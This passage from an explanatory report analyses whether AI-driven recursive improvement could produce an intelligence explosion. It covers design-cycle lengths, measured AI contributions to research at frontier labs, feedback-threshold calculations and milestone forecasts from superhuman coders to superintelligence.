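The cycles must take a finite total time, and the total gain must have no limit. Larger gains can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly.

If successive design cycles take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds. The first million cycles take only 14.4 months, but the total time keeps growing without limit. If the *n*th cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, all the cycles together take about 101 months, and capability becomes infinite at that point even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

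Each machine in Chalmers's series is better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the series satisfies the requirement about gains. Whether it would reach infinity by some date depends only on how quickly its design cycles shorten. His argument is about how far the series goes, so it doesn't address the length of the cycles.

### Solomonoff's shrinking cycles

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, suggested a way for cycles to shorten. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, and more machines would shorten that time further.

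Solomonoff's equations reach an "infinity point" at a time that depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the wait is 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Spending a hundred times as much therefore shortens the wait by a factor of less than five. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but in the 11-year case he thought it very likely that the scientific workforce would grow at least a hundredfold.

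Ord tells a simplified version. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The table compares this with a version in which every cycle must take at least three months. It shows computer speed as a multiple of the starting speed, counting only finished cycles.

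| Years since the start | Every cycle takes two years | Cycles halve, but not below three months | Cycles halve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | |
| 6 | 8 | 8,192 | |
| 10 | 32 | about 540 million | |

The two versions are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, the version with the three-month minimum grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. Before the speedup, the computers would have taken eight years to become 16 times as fast.

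The cycles can have a finite total length even if speed doesn't double each time. If speed grew with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation of computers was 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times, all the cycles together would take 3.3 years. If speed grew only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth was ten times as fast and the twentieth twenty times, the total would have no limit. Ord credits Moravec with this observation.

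These examples assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research, which was not true of Moore's law. They also assume that faster researchers can shorten every part of the cycle, including chip manufacturing.

### Cycles from seconds to decades

The generation time in AI development depends on what is being redesigned. Ord gives a range from seconds, for redesigning the tools around a model, to decades, for replacing the ultraviolet technique that factories use to print the most advanced chips. The times below are approximate.

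| What the designer improves | Length of one cycle | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and working methods | Seconds to days | Running test tasks |
| An existing model, by training it further | Days to weeks | Practice on new tasks |
| A new large model | Three months or more | The training run, plus earlier research and later tests |
| Chips of a new design | About a year | Making enough of them |
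| Chip factories and methods of making chips | Years to decades | Construction and engineering |

Short design cycles are the obvious place to look for an intelligence explosion. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds of changes to an agent's tools in about two weeks, without changing the agent's language model. Ord expects such loops to soon stop producing gains if the rest of the system stays the same.

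If better tools could at most triple what a model achieves, for example, a designer might get the whole gain in a week and then make no further gains until the next model was ready. A new model might make further tools possible, but the long-run pace would depend on how often new models arrived.

Chan and colleagues think training runs are the most important process of this kind, though they say nobody has direct evidence of how much such processes would limit progress. In their calculation of nine doublings in software quality, each doubling from the third onwards takes less time than a three-month training run. To keep to that schedule, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or much of the progress would have to come from changes that don't need a new model.

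They mention two ways around the delay. Developers can keep improving the same model through further training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with less training. It is unclear how far either can go. The second also involves a trade-off. If methods became eight times as efficient, a company could keep its three-month run and get the benefit of eight times as much compute, or halve the run to six weeks and get the benefit of only four times as much.

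Eth and Davidson raised a similar possibility, that AI systems could repeatedly shorten their successors' training. Ord expects the time to reach a minimum that further improvements can't reduce. Designing a successor directly might lower that minimum by avoiding training, but checking the successor would still take time.

Fast and slow loops also run at the same time, which limits what Li and colleagues' result shows. Their proof covers a system in which every gain in research labour arrives after the delay, but a company also gets some benefit immediately when it gives its existing model better tools. If that quick loop could sustain itself, an asymptote would still be possible in the equations. In practice the quick loop probably has a minimum length too, because even a small change takes time to make and test.

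### The phases of an explosion

A minimum generation time can end an acceleration long before capability reaches any limit of its own. If every cycle then added a fixed amount, capability would rise in a straight line. If every cycle multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would be exponential. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible, and describes how such an explosion could unfold:

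1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the cycles shorten and the growth rate climbs.
3. AI does all the work, but the cycles can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate.
4. Capability approaches an upper limit and levels off.

In the table of Solomonoff's cycles, the column with a three-month minimum shows the second and third phases. Growth speeds up for a little under four years and then continues at 16-fold a year.

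The steady third phase depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. A much better designer might achieve more in each cycle, and growth would then keep accelerating even after the cycles stopped getting shorter, because a minimum generation time limits the number of cycles in a year but not the gain from each one. Capability could also reach its upper limit before the cycles reach their minimum length, and the steady phase might then never appear.

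The practical effect depends on the length of the shortest useful cycle. If each cycle improves capability by 10%, a three-month cycle gives growth of 46% a year. A one-day cycle would give growth of about a million billion-fold a year, if capability could rise that far. Neither growth curve has a vertical asymptote, but people would hardly notice growth from the three-month cycle as an explosion, and they could not keep up with growth from the one-day cycle.

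So Ord's result makes an infinite rise much less likely, but he warns that progress could still be dangerously fast.

### What a growth curve can show

If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, and this pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite. Someone who saw this growth might still think it was heading for a vertical asymptote.

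More data would not settle whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on what happens at every higher level of capability. Growth could follow a hyperbola until capability had risen a millionfold and then become exponential, and the data up to that point would be the same as if growth continued to follow the hyperbola. Similarly, of the two series of cycles that began at one month, the one with an asymptote completes a million cycles in 13.5 months, and the one without takes only slightly longer, 14.4 months.

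This has already misled forecasters. In 1960, some fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of data and projected that the world population would become infinite. Li and colleagues recall that the projected date was Friday 13 November 2026.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposes that people add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, that computers add more as they get faster, and that each addition multiplies the speed of computers. He later calls the last assumption "surely too optimistic". In his equations, progress resembles ordinary exponential growth for a long time. If people working alone would double the speed of computers every two years, the growth rate would change as follows:

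| Time before speed becomes infinite | Growth rate compared with people working alone |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.03 times |
| 6 years | 1.14 times |
| 4 years | 1.33 times |
| 2 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 35 times |

An observer ten years before the asymptote would have to detect that computers were improving 3% faster than usual. Real measurements of AI capability are much too noisy for that, and the choice of scale can change whether growth looks exponential.

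Li and colleagues ask the easier question of how soon an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady growth. They use a version of Chan and colleagues' model with no delay, in which improvements arrive at random. They favor the observer by assuming the observer knows when each improvement arrived, how often improvements came at first, and exactly how quickly they would speed up if progress were accelerating. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer would need about 130 improvements, according to their formula, to decide with a 5% chance of error. About 60% of the expected time before the asymptote would then remain. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer would need only eight or nine improvements, but only about a tenth of the time would remain.

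The date would be uncertain even if we knew the model perfectly. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. For a doubling time of 4.5 months, the expected time left is 19 months, with a range of about 10 to 32. This range narrows only in proportion to the time left. Li and colleagues stress that these calculations illustrate the model and don't forecast real AI development.

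Ord still counts a rising growth rate as some evidence for an explosion, but thinks people should also look at how quickly generation times are falling and how far they could fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report generation times, especially for the initial training of large models and for later training on automatically checked problems.

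## What present AI systems contribute to building their successors

AI companies have published more about AI's share of the work than about the length of each design cycle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, has some of the most detailed figures. In May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before it first released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably slightly low, because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote, and ordinary software generated some of the rest.

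In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, offers one explanation. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work that AI can't speed up. Even if writing code now took no time, they could finish only twice as many of the same projects. An eightfold increase would therefore have to include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

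In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

The extra code also has to be reviewed, and human reviewers have become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every change as well. When the company tried this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

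### The work that Claude "leads"

Code is only part of AI research, so in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how much of AI development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated different kinds of work on a scale that Epoch AI developed.

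The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the areas it measured had reached AL5.

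Raj says the share started at less than 1% in February 2026, while Chan and colleagues say it rose from 1% in March. Both could be right, and either way nearly all the growth happened within six months.

The 26% is a share of the work and is a poor guide to speed. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other 74%, or smaller, if the work it leads is not what holds research back. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work that AI did.

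In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed someone to step in.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

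AI systems do best when people have already decided what counts as success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

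Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speedup in real training, because the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices under similar conditions, with people supplying the problem and a way to test solutions.

Anthropic also tried the more open-ended problem of whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. People will face this problem if they have to supervise a superintelligence. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, for example, a method that closed half the gap would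 bring the strong model to 70%.

Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared results, closed 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Their result is impressive, but the comparison is uneven because two people working a normal week would put in only about 80 hours. The agents' methods also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

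The agents could learn from a score after every attempt. Debugging often gives no such feedback, and AI systems have been weaker at it. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. According to Chan and colleagues, even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

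### Deciding what to try

Human researchers also choose which questions to ask and which results to believe. Anthropic tested part of this skill using sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's.

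These comparisons used moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher had made a poor decision. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's decision was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but these results don't show that they have better judgement than the researchers. They could be useful as a second opinion if someone can tell which of their suggestions to accept.

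Systems that carry out whole research projects have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. *Nature* published an account of the pipeline in March 2026. The pipeline's success shows that AI can produce a complete piece of research that reviewers accept, but workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and few accepted papers change how anyone builds AI.

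In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, but the authors had worked on the same questions, so they were better placed than most reviewers to spot an unconvincing answer that looked finished.

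### What researchers say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much AI increased their output. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported an average of about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Outside the company, a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

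People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the fourfold gain survey respondents reported, partly because many of them may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

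Even an accurate report of how much AI has raised a researcher's productivity wouldn't tell us how much faster the company as a whole is moving. Suppose a project takes two weeks of a researcher's work and two weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as productive, the work takes about a day, but the experiments still take two weeks, so the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

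### How fast the models are improving

The most direct evidence about overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models for 11 weeks, and also interviewed staff. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI to compare how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks the true speedup on well-specified tasks could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

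METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace rose by 90%, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers told METR that this help came mainly from using AI as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions.

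Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Its August risk report said that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report released with the model in September, likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

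These figures are more consistent than they seem. METR's is higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. If AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1.7, Anthropic was right that AI had not doubled the pace. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

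If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. Across the industry, training compute has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together multiply effective compute by about 13.5 a year. For ECI scores to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in training compute, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year. That is possible, but such a large jump is a good reason to take seriously METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the improvement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI developers can train their models on similar ones. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

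In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no increase in the length of the tasks its models could complete. He and METR could both be right, since a model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks but slowly on the ones researchers actually face.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*, 2026). METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

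The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each model had helped design the next, each design cycle would have lasted only a month or two. But the training runs may have overlapped, in which case the cycles were longer and several were in progress at once.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A company whose progress has doubled in speed may go on accelerating, or it may settle at the new pace. To find out which to expect, Cunningham and colleagues combine three numbers:

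return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × response of ECI to efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The return to research, r, is put at 1. The last number is set at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

Nobody has measured how much each additional ECI point increases research effort, but the increase would need to be 1/6.5, or about 15%, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to compensate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

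They then roughly estimate the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of 15%.

Feedback at this level would still speed up progress. On the logarithmic scale that the equation uses, 9% is 0.087, so the product is about 0.56. An initial improvement leads to a second one 0.56 times as large, the second leads to a third 0.56 times as large again, and so on. The total is

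1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + 0.18 + … ≈ 2.3

If compute and human staff kept growing as before, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its pace without the feedback. METR's figure of 1.9 could therefore reflect either feedback too weak to sustain itself or a point on the way to much faster progress.

The comparison between 15% and 9% is fragile because reasonable adjustments to the inputs change both numbers. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

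| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 18% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff are only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

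The estimate is above the threshold in the third and last rows. The third row uses an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers the later stages of training as well as the first. The last row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now contributes more than earlier points did, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the early points contributed almost nothing, the recent ones must have contributed more than the average.

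In three other rows, the estimate falls further below the threshold. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, each point has to add 18%. The estimate of 9% could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and twofold is the top of the range in METR's own survey. They also point out that labour is only one part of research, so making staff four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, and if compute can substitute for labour to a moderate degree, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort by only 59%.

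The fourfold figure also comes from Anthropic's staff describing Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points in the calculation are the distance to Opus 4.8. The 6.5 figure assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. That may be wrong if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many algorithms help mostly at large scale.

A second method doesn't rely on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, the gain in research effort per point equals the value of a point, measured in AI labour, multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. Based on the evidence they cite, the value of a point is 0.15 to 0.3 on the same logarithmic scale. Even at 0.3, AI researchers would have to account for about half of research spending for the gain to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly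 short. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI has reported that one part of it rose 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the share is growing quickly.

Two of the paper's nine authors, in a note published by METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues take the same calculation to show that AI has not yet reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it.

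### What this suggests about a superintelligence

Anthropic's speed test is the clearest evidence here that a better designer does better work. As the models improved, the speedup they achieved on the same task rose from 3 times to 52 times. But because the task stayed the same, the test can't show how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In real development, each model starts from code that earlier models have already improved, and a program that runs 52 times as fast leaves much less to gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite informal reports that AI systems working alone on an algorithm often stop finding improvements fairly soon.

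Present systems also do different work from what Good imagined. They write code, run experiments and adjust training procedures, mostly at people's request, and training still determines the next model's internal structure. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a network's weights directly, the network could do little more than move a paddle to meet a ball. The measured speedups therefore show how much AI helps with training, but provide almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence could replace training with direct design.

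Anthropic argues that even the kind of help AI gives now could speed up AI research considerably. In its view, most progress in AI is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If choosing a direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does the rest almost instantly, each researcher could direct about 20 times as much work, until they ran short of computers for experiments. The company also suggests that models may eventually acquire good research judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

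Most of the gain in language models' training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from the switch to transformers, which gives some reason to doubt that incremental work is enough. Anthropic cites the transformer as an example of the rare ideas that arrive years apart. If AI can't find such ideas, its help may speed up progress only temporarily. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

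## How many steps remain, and in what order

The number of steps between today's models and a superintelligence depends on what we count as a step. Suppose each new chess program is rated 100 Elo points higher than the last. Eight generations would raise the rating from 2,800, about the level of the best human players, to 3,600. Measured in Elo points, each generation covers an eighth of the distance. But gaining 800 points multiplies a program's expected odds when playing a given opponent by 100. Measured in odds, the first generation covers less than 1% of the distance and the last covers 44%. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, and he thinks general measures of AI have the same problem.

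Switching between odds and Elo points doesn't affect whether growth has a vertical asymptote, because if a quantity passes every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that makes a mistake in one hour out of ten works for ten hours between mistakes on average. At one mistake in a hundred hours the average is 100 hours, and with no mistakes it is infinite, even though the system's reliability has only risen from 90% to 100%.

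METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, behaves similarly. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, however long the job. The model might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or have original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, so METR can't reliably measure longer horizons.

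Measuring the distance to superintelligence in effective compute has the same weakness. Ord says that even with unlimited effective compute, developers might not know how to train a model for work that no program can score. Someone could therefore predict every doubling of effective compute correctly and still be wrong about when superintelligence arrives.

### Milestones between a coder and a superintelligence

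Forecasters can also measure progress by the jobs that AI has learned to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, use four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
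- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The definition of "vastly better" raises the problem of scale again. It requires a superintelligent AI researcher to be twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher's work is worth eight times the median researcher's, the gap is three doublings, so the AI's work must be six doublings above the best researcher's, or worth 64 times as much. If the best researcher's work is worth only twice the median researcher's, the AI's work needs to be worth only four times the best researcher's.

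Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people working without AI would take to cross each gap between milestones, with the same staff and computers throughout. They then estimate how much faster software would improve with AI's help.

| Gap | Human-only time, median | Human-only time, 80% range | Speed-up at the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 and 25 |
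| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 and 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 and 2,000 |

They explain the four-year estimate by considering what a superhuman coder might lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing important, in which case the gap takes no time. They give a 25% chance that it needs new practice tasks that take no more compute than the old ones, which people would take about two years to develop. They split the remaining 60% evenly between tasks that need much more compute and a scientific problem that needs new methods, either of which would take about five years.

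Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast as people do now, but would initially speed up research overall only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. METR put the recent speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times, and AI caused only part of it.

If the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each human-year of work completed, the estimates imply an average speed-up of about 10 between the coder and the researcher, so four years of work would take 4.8 months. The table shows the same calculation for all three gaps, then with different speed-ups.

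| Speed-up | Coder to researcher | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast: 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | about 10 months |
| Half as large throughout | 9.5 months | 7.1 months | 3.8 months | about 20 months |
| Triples at each milestone: 5, 15, 45, 135 | 5.8 months | 9.2 months | 15.4 months | about 2.5 years |
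| Stays at 5 | 9.6 months | 3.8 years | 19 years | about 24 years |
| No help from AI | 4 years | 19 years | 95 years | 118 years |

Halving the speed-up only doubles the time, so how the speed-up grows matters more. The time humans alone would need rises about fivefold from each gap to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the speed-up to rise five- to tenfold at each milestone, which is enough to make each gap shorter than the last. If it only tripled, each gap would take longer than the one before, even though each machine would be a far better designer than its predecessor.

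Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation draws each number from its range and gives a median of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. If the coder arrived in March 2027, as their scenario assumes, the median date for superintelligence would be April 2028. But the 80% range for that date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, mainly because nobody knows how long people would need to close the final gap. The top of the range for that gap is more than 400,000 times the bottom. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Four outside forecasters expected the gap between coder and researcher to take 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation.

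The final gap also looks too short for present methods, because at the forecast speed-ups it lasts about two months, less time than one full-size training run takes.

### A later model based on research taste

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. The model first predicts when an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, will arrive, based mainly on METR's time horizons. It then tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

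The new model put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the old one, mostly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Lifland's own median was the middle of 2032. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with METR's figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. If the faster trend continues, the automated coder will arrive sooner. The trend is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards, because a company with plenty of automated coders soon runs short of compute for experiments.

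From then on, progress in the model depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. Otherwise, the acceleration may fade until the company gets more compute. The simulations include both outcomes, and some reach superintelligence within months of the first superhuman AI researcher.

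With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. His overall judgement raises these to 30% and 60%, because AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. Lifland co-wrote an earlier forecast of about a year, but now thinks it will probably take longer. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this question than on when coding will be automated.

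### Four routes that can run in parallel

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, rather than a single sequence of steps. The routes are scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive improvement.

Its start and finish are also further apart than those in the milestone forecasts. It starts with a system as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it has to do so in about a year. That is at least 100,000 person-years of expert work.

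Scaling could greatly increase what AI systems can do together, even if no individual model became more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that lasted ten years, work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000. Millions of human-level systems running much faster than people might then collectively qualify as a superintelligence. The main doubt is whether the world could supply enough chips, energy and money for long enough.

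A new paradigm would change the basic method, for example by replacing the transformer or the way developers train it. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to look harder for one if present methods stop improving. Nobody can forecast such a change from past trends. One invention might achieve what was expected to take years, or a new paradigm might not come.

Groups of AI agents could become more capable through better organisation. Human companies need layers of managers partly because people can exchange only so much information, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. But today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, with little real specialisation. It is unclear whether near-identical copies can gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

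Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three kinds by analogy with human evolution. In the "genetic" kind, AI improves the code and hardware of its successors. In the "memetic" kind, it produces proofs, tools and training data that later systems can use, much as people build on textbooks. In the "cooperative" kind, specialisation saves resources, which support a larger group and more specialisation. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with all the right books. Human genes change slowly, so recent human progress came mostly from culture and cooperation, but an AI could also change its own design quickly.

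Progress on one route can help the others. Cheaper computing allows larger collectives, which might discover a new paradigm, and that might make scaling cheaper again. An obstacle on one route therefore doesn't necessarily stop the rest. But they could all stall if developers had no reliable way to tell whether a new system was better than the last at work beyond human ability.

### Which abilities come first

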